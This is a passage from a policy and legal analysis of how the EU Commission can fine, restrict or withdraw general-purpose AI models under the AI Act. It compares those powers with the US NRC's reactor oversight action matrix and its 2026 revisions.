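### Would the Commission use this power against a major US provider?

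Most of the relevant providers are American, so withdrawing a model would also be a political act. Soares reports that after the Commission announced a €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Help Net Security wrote that the new AI powers could worsen already tense relations. Removing a leading American model from the EU market would probably provoke a much stronger reaction than a fine.

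Withdrawing a model would also hurt Europeans. When the US order cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026, Regnier stressed their benefits, including for cyber defence. He said that such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the episode showed why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*. Having wanted European companies to have these models in June, the Commission would find it awkward to withdraw them a few months later. But a safety measure that applied to every provider would not discriminate in the sense Regnier meant.

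There are also reasons to think the Commission might act. It announced the Google fine despite hostility in Washington. Regnier told journalists that the EU wants the most modern models but will not lower its safety standards, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. In their open letter, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others urge the EU to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. The organisations behind an earlier letter, sent before the powers took effect, argued that the system's credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

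The American government's order against Anthropic also makes it harder for Washington to argue that governments should not be able to block a model. Even Anthropic, which contested the order, accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic could still dispute the Commission's evidence, but could hardly argue that no regulator should have this power.

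In November 2026, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the EU now hopes to revive its push for a global agreement on AI. The Commission might now be less afraid of retaliation, or more reluctant to start a dispute while it is looking for partners in Washington.

The EU seems unlikely to force the complete withdrawal of a leading American model unless a grave incident occurs or the provider openly refuses to cooperate. A temporary restriction on a new version is more plausible, because customers would not yet depend on it and the provider could keep selling the old one.

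A company may also restrict or withdraw a model before the Commission formally requests it. Acting first lets the company choose what to switch off and how to explain it to customers. In Perez's study of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, the system was stopped in only 241. Companies and other private bodies made the decision in 76 of those cases, compared with 58 stops by administrative or executive order. Two language models did most of the classification and often disagreed, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

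## What happens if a provider refuses, and how can it defend itself?

If a provider refuses to answer a question, open its model to testing or add a safeguard, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 of the AI Act. The Commission can do this as early as the first unanswered information request, and can still evaluate the model or request its withdrawal afterwards.

### Grounds for a fine

In the text published by the European Commission, Article 101 allows a fine when a provider has intentionally or negligently:

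- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act without first making a request. For example, it could fine a provider that has no copyright policy, which Article 53 requires, even if it had never asked for one. Fines for refusing to provide information, give access or take measures punish the refusal itself, so the Commission can impose them even if the model turns out to be harmless.

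The Act does not define intent or negligence, but the EU courts have done so in other fields. In *Schenker* (2013), a cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault without knowing that it is breaking the law, if it could not have been unaware of the anti-competitive nature of its conduct. The Court also held that wrong advice from a lawyer does not excuse the company. It took a similar view of data protection fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), and added that the authority need not show that management knew of the infringement. An AI company that misread the Act would therefore rarely escape a fine on that ground. A company that ignored the August 2026 letters because they were titled "Simple request for information" would have a somewhat better argument, because the misleading words came from the Commission.

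Some refusals are probably lawful. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that the Commission may make a company supply facts and documents in a competition investigation but may not force it to admit an infringement. *AM & S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010) let a company withhold correspondence with its lawyers about its defence, but only if the lawyers are independent of the company and qualified in the EU. The AI Act mentions neither protection, but both rest on general principles of EU law, so the courts would probably apply them here too. The protection for lawyers' correspondence would not cover advice to an American provider from its own legal department or from a lawyer qualified only in California.

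### How large can a fine be?

The maximum depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% × annual worldwide turnover.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
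| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The fixed sum makes the rule harsher on small companies. A start-up with an annual turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount. For fines under Article 99, which concern AI systems, the Act applies the lower of the two amounts to small and medium-sized companies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this to slightly larger ones. Fines under Article 101 have no such limit, so the start-up would have to rely on the Commission's duty to keep the fine proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

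A provider that belongs to a larger group may face a much higher maximum fine than it would based on its own turnover. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes fines under the Act as based on the whole group's turnover. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary might contest a fine based on group turnover.

### Can a provider pay and carry on?

The sentence in Article 101 that gives the Commission its power to penalise providers mentions only fines, as does the article's title. But the article also lists what the Commission must consider when "fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment is a charge that grows each day until a company complies. The reference to it is probably left over from drafting, since several EU laws, including the DSA, provide for both penalties. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 also refers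 to periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits, but the Commission cannot use an implementing regulation to create a penalty that the Act does not contain.

The Omnibus further weakens any claim to this power. Its new Article 75c expressly allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day against companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises directly. The legislators added this article in July 2026 but left Article 101 unchanged.

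A model provider therefore faces a single fine, which may be smaller than the cost of complying. The maximum, 3% of annual turnover, is about 11 days' sales. For a company that turns over €20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, that is €600 million, or 12% of its annual EU sales of €5 billion. If withdrawing a model would cost the company more than that in a year, even the maximum fine would be cheaper than a year of compliance.

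If the company still refuses after a first fine, the Commission could fine it again. EU law forbids punishing a company twice for the same conduct, but a refusal that continues after the first decision is arguably new conduct, especially if the Commission has sent a fresh request with a new deadline. The Commission would have to repeat the whole procedure for each fine.

If the company also runs its own chatbot on the model, the AI Office might be able to act against the chatbot as an AI system, but only for a breach of the rules for AI systems or of the Office's orders under them. The company in the example could then have to pay about €2.7 million a day, reaching €600 million after 219 days. But the payments would not directly stop it from selling the model to other businesses.

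The Commission also has to collect any fine it imposes. The EU treaties let it enforce fines through national courts, which is enough against a company with property or bank accounts in Europe but much less useful against a small foreign developer that only offers model weights for download.

### From the opening of proceedings to a decision

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs the procedure for fining a provider. The Commission first opens proceedings, for which the regulation requires neither a particular level of suspicion nor a public announcement. The Commission can request information, evaluate the model and request measures before this step, so it may already have most of its evidence when it opens proceedings.

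The Commission must then send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out the case against it. The provider has at least 21 days to reply. The draft of March 2026 allowed only 14, according to PPC Land. A provider can ask for more time, as it can with access to a model, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. A document sent electronically counts as received only on the day the Commission sends an acknowledgement, so filing in the last hour is risky.

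The provider's reply must be in writing, in an official EU language, and no longer than 50 pages. The annex to the regulation requires at least 12-point type and allows at most 4,700 characters a page, or 235,000 in all. The provider can attach evidence in annexes that don't count towards the limit, provided they are proportionate and contain no further argument. In a dispute over whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the test results will probably matter more than the written argument. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in EU competition cases.

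A provider can access the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. The provider itself gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share its contents with their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. No one on the provider's side may see internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel.

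This arrangement protects competitors and customers who have given the Commission information, but it makes the provider's defence harder. The engineers who built a model usually understand it best, but they cannot read the unredacted evidence. The provider has to find outside experts to assess that evidence while the time for its reply is already running. In a complicated case, the provider seems almost certain to request an extension.

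After the reply, the Commission either fines the provider or, if it finds no grounds to do so, must close the proceedings by decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the complainant may comment before the Commission closes it. The regulation sets no deadline for either outcome. Under the DSA, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X. It opened proceedings in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025.

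Closing a case does not end the matter for good. The Commission can reopen it, including when:

- measures it requested have proved ineffective;
- the provider has not respected binding commitments;
- the decision to close rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information;
- the systemic risks posed by the model have changed significantly.

The word "including" means other reasons may suffice. The last reason on the list is a little strange, because a fine punishes past conduct and a model can become riskier without any fault of the provider, for example if criminals discover a new use for it. The Commission could then reopen the file, but it would still have to prove one of the four grounds in Article 101 before imposing a fine.

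### How long does the Commission have?

The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years start when it stops. The period therefore has not started for a provider that has never published its training summary.

Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct restarts the five-year limitation period. The regulation's examples are information requests, requests for access to a model, the opening of proceedings and invitations to a structured dialogue. Because the invitation restarts the period, a provider cannot make it expire by prolonging the talks.

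The Commission has at most ten years to impose a fine, not counting time when a case about its decision is pending in the EU courts. If a company gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would at first have until October 2031 to fine it. A further information request about the matter in March 2030 would extend the deadline to March 2035. Another in 2034 would extend it only to October 2036, because of the ten-year limit.

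Once a fine is final, the Commission has five more years to collect it, and action to enforce payment restarts that period too. These limits apply only to fines, and the regulation sets no limitation period for requesting measures under Article 93.

### Rights when the Commission requests measures without a fine

Many disputes may never reach fine proceedings. If the Commission asks a provider to add a safeguard or withdraw a model, the rules on preliminary findings and the 21-day period do not apply. The provider's main protection is then a single sentence of the Act, which extends Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to model providers "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

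Regulation 2019/1020 is the EU's general law on checking products such as toys and machinery. Article 18 (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, communicate it without delay, and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. Before taking the measure, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority may act first, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Interim measures against a model would presumably fall under this exception.

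Ten working days is usually two weeks, so a provider can have less time to argue against the withdrawal of its main product than against a fine of €15 million. The implementing regulation does not give it access to the file at this stage. The provider could invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to see their own file, subject to confidentiality.

It is unclear how many of the Commission's steps Article 94 covers. Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order", which read literally could include every information request. A company would then have two weeks to comment on a set of questions before receiving them, which the legislators are unlikely to have intended. The case for applying Article 94 is stronger for access to a model, which the Commission must request by formal decision. If the article applies there, the provider could contest the terms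 of access before the decision, though the Commission would not have to agree. This would partly answer AI & Partners' objection about those terms.

Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020 would help providers more, but Article 94 of the AI Act imports only Article 18. Article 19 requires national authorities to withdraw or recall a product that presents a serious risk "where there is no other effective means available" to eliminate it. A provider could still cite Article 19 as an example of what proportionality means in EU product law, but could not claim it as a right.

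### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 gives the courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. Increases are rare, but in 2007 the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, slightly raised a fine on the chemicals company BASF for its part in a vitamin cartel.

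The courts have less freedom with a request for a restriction or withdrawal. The provider would bring an ordinary action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, arguing for example that the Commission lacked the power, broke an essential procedural rule or acted disproportionately. The court can uphold the request or annul all or part of it, but it cannot replace a withdrawal with a filter that it considers sufficient. If the Commission loses because its procedure was poor or its evidence was thin, it can correct the fault and make a new request.

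A provider may be able to challenge an information request in the same way. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire that the Commission had sent to a cement company, because the Commission's reasons for it were too vague. That questionnaire was a formal decision, and Article 91 does not use the word "decision". But a provider can probably challenge an Article 91 request too, because it carries the risk of a fine, as a request for measures does.

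A provider must normally file an action for annulment with the court within two months, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the request was open to challenge and the provider missed this deadline, the courts would probably treat the request as final and not let the provider contest it later, when the Commission fines it for refusing.

Bringing a case does not suspend the Commission's measure. The court may order a suspension under Article 278 of the same treaty, but the applicant must show a plausible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and interests that outweigh the opposing ones. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because they can be compensated with money later. A start-up whose only model faced withdrawal might persuade the court that it would not survive until the judgment, but a company with large sales outside Europe would find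 that difficult.

Suspensions are even harder to get in safety cases. When Pfizer challenged the EU's ban on its antibiotic in animal feed, it also asked the court to suspend the ban. The court's president refused in June 1999, ruling that public health came first, and the ban stayed in place until Pfizer lost the main case in September 2002. If an AI model were withdrawn for three years, it would be obsolete by the time its provider won.

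A demand for a model's weights could cause a different kind of harm, since nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. Amazon made a similar argument against a duty under the DSA to publish information about its advertising, and won a suspension in September 2023. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned it. He accepted that Amazon was likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the law's objectives. An AI company might do slightly better, because the Commission must keep the weights confidential, whereas Amazon had to publish its information. But the Commission could argue that this confidentiality makes the harm unlikely.

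A fine is less of a burden during a court case than a request to withdraw a model, because the Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment. A withdrawal request takes effect at once, but only the provider can carry it out. A provider confident of winning could therefore keep selling the model while the court considered the request. If the court annulled the request, any fine for ignoring it would lose its basis. If the court upheld it, the Commission could take into account when setting the fine that the provider had refused knowingly, possibly for years.

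## How does the NRC decide how closely to oversee a reactor?

The NRC oversees more than 90 operating power reactors. Since April 2000 it has used the same basic method for all of them, the Reactor Oversight Process. NRC inspectors and the licensees (the companies licensed to run the reactors) supply information about each reactor's safety. The NRC gives each result a colour according to its importance, and the colours determine the reactor's column in the action matrix. Unlike the AI Act, the matrix sets out in advance what the licensee and the NRC should do next for a reactor in each column.

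The current rules are in the NRC's Inspection Manual Chapter 0305, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued on 14 May 2026. The NRC wrote the manual for its staff, but anyone can read it.

### Inspection findings

Each site has at least two resident inspectors, and specialist teams visit from the NRC's regional offices. They look for performance deficiencies, which are roughly cases where the licensee failed to meet a requirement or standard and could have foreseen and prevented the failure. Suppose a safety pump fails because the licensee never wrote a proper maintenance procedure. The deficiency is the missing procedure, and the NRC measures its importance by how much the failed pump raised the risk of an accident. If the pump failed through no fault of the licensee, the NRC makes no finding, though it may deal with the pump under other rules.

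A deficiency becomes an inspection finding only if it is more than minor, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). For many findings, the colour then depends on core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per year in which the reactor core is badly damaged. The NRC estimates the increase that the deficiency caused:

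ΔCDF = CDF with the deficiency − normal CDF.

It can also use the frequency of accidents with a large early release of radioactive material, for which the thresholds are ten times lower. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) gives these values:

| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
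| Green | Very low | Up to 10^-6 | Up to 10^-7 |
| White | Low | Above 10^-6, up to 10^-5 | Above 10^-7, up to 10^-6 |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10^-5, up to 10^-4 | Above 10^-6, up to 10^-5 |
| Red | High | Above 10^-4 | Above 10^-5 |

An increase of 10^-6 means one extra core damage accident in a million years of operation. The result depends on how long the problem lasted as well as how bad it was. Suppose the failed pump raises the core damage frequency by 8 × 10^-5 a year for as long as it is out of service. If that lasts 30 days, the increase averaged over a year is

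8 × 10^-5 × 30/365 ≈ 6.6 × 10^-6,

which is White. After 90 days it would be about 2 × 10^-5, or Yellow. If the licensee had fixed the pump within four days, the finding would have been Green.

The NRC groups its oversight into seven "cornerstones" of safety. For security, emergency preparedness and radiation protection, it relies mostly on set criteria, because core damage frequency is little help in judging a weak security fence or a badly run evacuation drill. A Yellow finding about security and a Yellow finding about a pump count equally in the matrix, although the NRC has not measured them on the same scale.

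An inspector can normally settle a Green finding. A panel of NRC officials must review any finding that may be White or worse, and the NRC aims to reach a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem. The licensee can appeal, but the finding counts in the matrix until the NRC notifies the licensee in writing of a change.

Once a finding is final, it counts from the start of the quarter in which the inspectors presented it to the licensee, so a reactor's column can change retrospectively. In an example from the manual, a licensee resolves a Yellow finding during the first quarter, and inspectors present a new problem in March. In the second quarter, the NRC decides that the new problem is Yellow too. Both findings were open in the first quarter, so the reactor counts as having been in Column 4 since 1 January.

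### Performance indicators

Licensees also send the NRC data on a set of performance indicators, about three weeks after the end of each quarter. One of these tracks unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor:

indicator = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / hours of operation in the last four quarters.

The indicator turns White above three unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, or roughly a year, so a reactor with four in that time would be White.

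Old scrams drop out of the calculation after a year, so an indicator can return to Green before anyone has checked whether the licensee solved the problem. In that case, the NRC opens a substitute finding with the indicator's previous colour, which counts until the licensee passes the relevant inspection. If a finding and an indicator have the same cause, the NRC should not count that cause twice.

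### The columns

| Column | Trigger | Licensee's response | NRC inspection | Who meets the licensee | Regulatory action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | All inputs Green, or White findings that the licensee identified | Corrects the problems itself | Baseline | No special meeting | None |
| 2. Regulatory Response | White inputs, except licensee-identified findings | Analyses the causes and corrects them | Baseline and procedure 95001 | Branch chief or division director | Supplemental inspection only |
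| 3. Degraded Performance | One Yellow input | Analyses the causes, including any weakness in safety culture | Baseline and procedure 95002 | Head of the NRC regional office | Supplemental inspection only |
| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | Two or more Yellow inputs, or one Red | Adopts an improvement plan and has outsiders assess its safety culture | Baseline and procedure 95003 | The NRC's executive director for operations, or a deputy | Letter confirming the licensee's commitments; possibly a demand for information or an order |
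| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | Has outsiders assess its safety culture | Oversight under the separate process for shut-down reactors | Executive director or a deputy, and the commissioners | Shutdown order; order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence |

A reactor in **Column 1** gets the baseline inspections that every reactor receives. The NRC expects the licensee to put any problem into its corrective action programme, its system for recording and fixing faults. If the licensee itself found a White problem, the NRC reviews the licensee's analysis of it during these inspections.

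**Column 2** adds a supplemental inspection under procedure 95001. The inspectors mostly check whether the licensee understood the causes and whether its corrections should last. If several White inputs belong to the same cornerstone, the licensee must also examine them together, in case they share a cause.

In **Column 3**, the NRC follows procedure 95002 and makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends. If the inspectors find that a poor safety culture contributed to the problem and that the licensee missed this, the NRC can request an independent assessment. After three years in the column, the licensee may have to explain itself to the five commissioners who head the NRC.

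**Column 4** brings a much broader inspection, under procedure 95003, which covers the licensee's management and safety culture as well as its equipment. The manual advises doing it in phases, so that the NRC learns early whether the reactor can safely keep running. The licensee is expected to meet the commissioners within six months, though the commissioners can choose a later date. Afterwards the NRC must issue a confirmatory action letter, which lists the improvements the licensee has promised. The NRC should consider the column's other measures, including an order to shut down the reactor. It does not have to use them, but it can do so before the inspection is complete.

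The NRC places a reactor in **Column 5** only if it judges that it can no longer rely on the licensee. No number of coloured inputs leads there automatically. The manual gives three examples of what may justify this judgment: several serious violations, a loss of confidence that the licensee can run the plant within its design limits, and repeated failure to stop serious problems from recurring. The NRC generally expects a reactor to pass through Column 4 first, but the manual states that this is not required. Once the NRC finds the performance unacceptable, it issues a shutdown order. It appears never to have placed a reactor in this column.

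Inspection Manual Chapter 0350 sets out a separate process for reactors shut down because of performance problems. To enter it, a reactor must be in Column 4 or 5 or have had a significant operational event. The reactor must also be shut down or about to be, and be under a regulatory hold, such as an order. NRC managers must also decide to use the process. A panel then oversees the plant, using a checklist of what has to happen before it restarts. The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, which flooded in 2011 during a long shutdown, entered the process that December and restarted two years later.

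The separate process does not imply that the licensee's performance is unacceptable. A licensee may voluntarily shut down its reactor and agree on improvements with the NRC without ever entering Column 5. It may also stay in Column 4 after a voluntary shutdown if NRC managers see no need for the separate process.

### Powers outside the matrix

The manual states that nothing in it restricts the NRC from taking any action necessary under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the main American law on civilian nuclear power. The NRC can therefore order a reactor to shut down whichever column of the action matrix it is in. NRC regulations allow such an order to take effect immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee can demand a hearing and can meanwhile ask for the order's immediate effect to be lifted.

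The NRC issued its best-known order before the matrix existed. On 31 March 1987, it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. A core damage calculation would have been little help, because the NRC no longer trusted the people running the reactors.

The power also matters because the matrix can miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had been under ordinary oversight until then. In late 2001, the NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down early for inspection, but they accepted a compromise that let it run until February 2002.

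The NRC also has a separate enforcement policy, which includes fines, for wilful violations, conduct that obstructs its work and violations with actual safety consequences. Such a violation affects the reactor's column in the matrix only if there is also an underlying performance deficiency. A licensee that falsified a record, for example, could pay a heavy fine and remain in Column 1.

### How a reactor returns to Column 1

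A reactor can leave a higher column only after its licensee satisfies all the objectives of the supplemental inspection for the highest column the reactor has reached. The passage of time or better indicators alone are not enough. If the licensee falls short, the finding stays open and the inspectors come back. Once the licensee passes and the NRC confirms the change in a letter, the finding stops counting as of the date of the inspectors' final meeting with the licensee.

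Until May 2023, a finding counted in the action matrix for at least four quarters, however soon the licensee fixed the problem. The NRC then dropped that minimum, so a finding can now stop counting sooner.

To leave Column 4, the licensee must also carry out the actions in the confirmatory action letter. The reactor stays in the column until the NRC has checked them, even if no coloured finding remains open. According to the manual, real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. When the NRC is satisfied, the reactor moves to whichever column its remaining inputs indicate, so it can go straight from Column 4 to Column 1. The NRC may continue some extra oversight for up to two years, including up to 200 hours of additional inspection.

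### Deviations

In rare cases the NRC may do more or less than a reactor's column prescribes, which the manual calls an action matrix deviation. A deviation changes the NRC's response but not the reactor's column, so a licensee cannot use one to obtain a better rating.

The head of the regional office requests the deviation in a memorandum that explains the reactor's problems, the normal response and the proposed alternative. The director of the NRC's reactor office must agree, and the executive director for operations must approve the request and inform the commissioners. The NRC then sends the memorandum to the licensee and publishes it, apart from sensitive security information. The agency also lists deviations on a public web page, reviews them with senior managers once a year and considers whether each one reveals a fault in the rules.

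In 2005, for example, the NRC approved a deviation from the action matrix so that it could follow up a leak of contaminated water into the ground at Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City. The leak had not produced the kind of finding that would normally justify the extra oversight.

The NRC also has considerable discretion that is not counted as a deviation. It can widen a supplemental inspection if the licensee is not meeting its responsibilities, continue extra oversight after a reactor leaves Column 4, and disregard an old design fault that the licensee found through a voluntary review and corrected.

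### Pilgrim, 2013–2019

The Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, shows how a reactor could reach Column 4 without a Yellow or Red input. The plant, owned by Entergy, had several unplanned shutdowns in 2013. By the end of the year two of its indicators were White, one for the number of unplanned scrams and one for scrams with complications. At that time, two White inputs in the same cornerstone were enough for Column 3, and the NRC moved Pilgrim there in early 2014.

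Late that year, the NRC carried out a 95002 inspection and found that Entergy had not fully corrected the problems. It kept both issues open as White findings, although the indicators had improved. On 27 January 2015, a blizzard cut Pilgrim's connections to the grid and the reactor shut down. A safety relief valve did not work properly when operators tried to use it. The NRC concluded that Entergy had missed a similar failure during a storm two years earlier, and issued a White finding for this on 1 September 2015. Pilgrim now had a third White input and a cornerstone that had been degraded for more than a year, so the NRC moved it to Column 4.

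Six weeks later, Entergy announced that it would close the plant by June 2019, mainly for financial reasons. The NRC still carried out the 95003 inspection, in three stages between January 2016 and January 2017. During the last stage, the team's leader wrote in an internal email that the plant seemed overwhelmed just trying to run the station. The NRC accidentally sent the email to a local campaigner. The agency nevertheless concluded that Pilgrim could operate safely, and in August 2017 it issued a confirmatory action letter listing the improvements Entergy had promised.

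Pilgrim spent about three and a half years in Column 4 without the NRC ordering it to close. The NRC returned it to Column 1 in March 2019, and the reactor shut down permanently on 31 May.

Arkansas Nuclear One reached the same column in a different way. In March 2013 a crane collapsed and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing one worker and damaging equipment. The NRC issued Yellow findings over the accident in 2014 and more over poor flood protection in January 2015. It moved both of the plant's reactors to Column 4 in March 2015 and back to Column 1 in June 2018.

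### The 2026 changes to the matrix

Arkansas Nuclear One would still reach Column 4 today, but Pilgrim would never leave Column 2. Since May 2026 several White inputs no longer add up to a higher column. The earlier rules are in the October 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*:

| Open inputs | October 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One White finding that the licensee identified | Column 2 | Column 1 |
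| One or two other White inputs | Column 2 | Column 2 |
| Three White inputs in one cornerstone | Column 3 | Column 2 |
| Three White inputs in each of two cornerstones | Column 4 | Column 2 |
| One Yellow input | Column 3 | Column 3 |
| One Yellow and one White input, with the cornerstone degraded for more than five quarters | Column 4 | Column 3 |
| Two Yellow inputs, or one Red | Column 4 | Column 4 |

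The NRC had already relaxed the rule once, in December 2015, three months after Pilgrim entered Column 4, when it raised the number of White inputs needed to degrade a cornerstone from two to three. Now White inputs alone cannot degrade a cornerstone, however many there are. Column 4 is still called "Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone", although a repetitive problem is no longer a separate criterion for placing a reactor there.

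The NRC also changed how it describes the colours. It lowered White from "low-to-moderate" to "low" significance and Yellow from "substantial" to "moderate", but kept the core damage thresholds the same.

NRC staff explained the changes to the matrix in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025). They argued that each White finding should receive the attention its own risk warrants, and that a 95001 inspection can already expand to cover several White findings. They expected the exemption for licensee-identified findings to encourage companies to look for problems, and estimated that licensees had identified about 20% of White findings. They also noted that, since 2015, no reactor had moved to Column 3 because of accumulated White inputs.

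That last statistic is less reassuring than it seems. It leaves out Pilgrim's move in September 2015, because that move was from Column 3 to Column 4. Abolishing a rule that has hardly been used for ten years also saves the NRC very little work.

The risks from separate deficiencies also add up, at least roughly. Three unrelated deficiencies that each raise the core damage frequency by 9 × 10^-6 a year together raise it by about 2.7 × 10^-5. A single finding of that size would be Yellow and put the reactor in Column 3, but three White findings leave it in Column 2. The old rule was crude too, since it treated three barely White findings the same as three nearly Yellow ones. The NRC could have replaced it with a limit on the total increase in core damage frequency.

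The staff acknowledged that a reactor with persistent problems might now stay in Column 2 "longer than appropriate". The NRC would also lose the independent look at safety culture that comes with a 95002 inspection. The staff said the NRC could separately inspect the plant's working environment or approve a deviation. But someone would have to justify either step for each reactor, whereas the old rule applied automatically.

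The commissioners approved the changes in January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) on the staff's paper. The *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners voted against at least part of the package, which also covered other subjects. Ho Nieh, now the NRC's chairman, approved the whole package and called the recommendations sound in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025).

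Matthew Marzano supported the credit for licensee-identified findings but thought it was too early to stop adding up White inputs. In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, he wrote that the credit might already remove so many White findings that three of the remaining ones would be a good indicator of declining performance. He also expected changes to how inspectors screen findings, and wanted to know the combined effect first. The commissioners approved new screening criteria two months later.

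### The cut in baseline inspections

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a smaller baseline inspection programme. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this programme, savings made in 2025 and further changes proposed for security inspections together reduce baseline hours by 38%. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) instead gives separate cuts of 38% for safety and 50% for security.

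The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) schedules a 175-hour engineering inspection every three years rather than every year. The team that checks how well a licensee finds and fixes its own problems will also come every three years and have two fewer members. The commissioners had rejected that change, from two years to three, in March 2023. Resident inspectors will take over some of the specialists' work, and inspectors can work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. Under the new screening criteria, the NRC will record fewer Green findings.

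The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives several reasons for revising its baseline inspections. Reactors perform better than they did in 2000, technology has improved, and some inspections took many hours but found little. The proposal also cites two political instructions. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing it to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

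Critics' main objection was to an earlier plan, the staff's 2019 proposal for fewer inspections. Leading Democrats in the House of Representatives opposed it, as did Jeff Baran, then a commissioner, who said the NRC should not weaken its safety oversight to save money. The staff later withdrew the plan. Marzano gave a similar warning in October 2025, in comments on the matrix rather than the March decision. He wrote that extensive changes were supportable only if the NRC could still detect a decline in performance.

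The matrix depends on inspections for much of its information, so fewer inspections could keep a reactor in Column 1 because nobody has found its problems. The NRC staff's review of 84 findings from 2015 to 2024, all White or worse, gives this worry some support. About 65% came to light through events, follow-up inspections, licensees' reports or resident inspectors' checks, which suggests that the NRC would still learn of many problems. But the other 35%, or about 29 findings, came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety, the same three areas where the NRC says strong performance justifies less inspection. The NRC could reply that 29 findings in ten years is very few for more than 90 reactors.

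Recording fewer Green findings also has a drawback, because the NRC looks for patterns in them, such as 20 findings in a year that involve human error. According to the staff, plants that reached such a threshold were at least twice as likely as others to leave Column 1 within the next year. If inspectors record fewer findings, fewer plants will reach the threshold, however well or badly they are run. In January the commissioners asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds, but the May manual kept the figure of 20.

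The NRC is also changing what counts as White. In August 2026, its *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) removed two grounds for rating a radiation finding above Green: a compromised ability to measure workers' doses and a substantial potential for overexposure. Either one now shows only that a deficiency is more than minor.

The commissioners have ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months and a broader assessment of how the changes work together. They also told the staff that the inspection programme could be adjusted again if safety performance declined significantly, but did not define a significant decline.

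## How do the Commission's steps compare with the action matrix columns?

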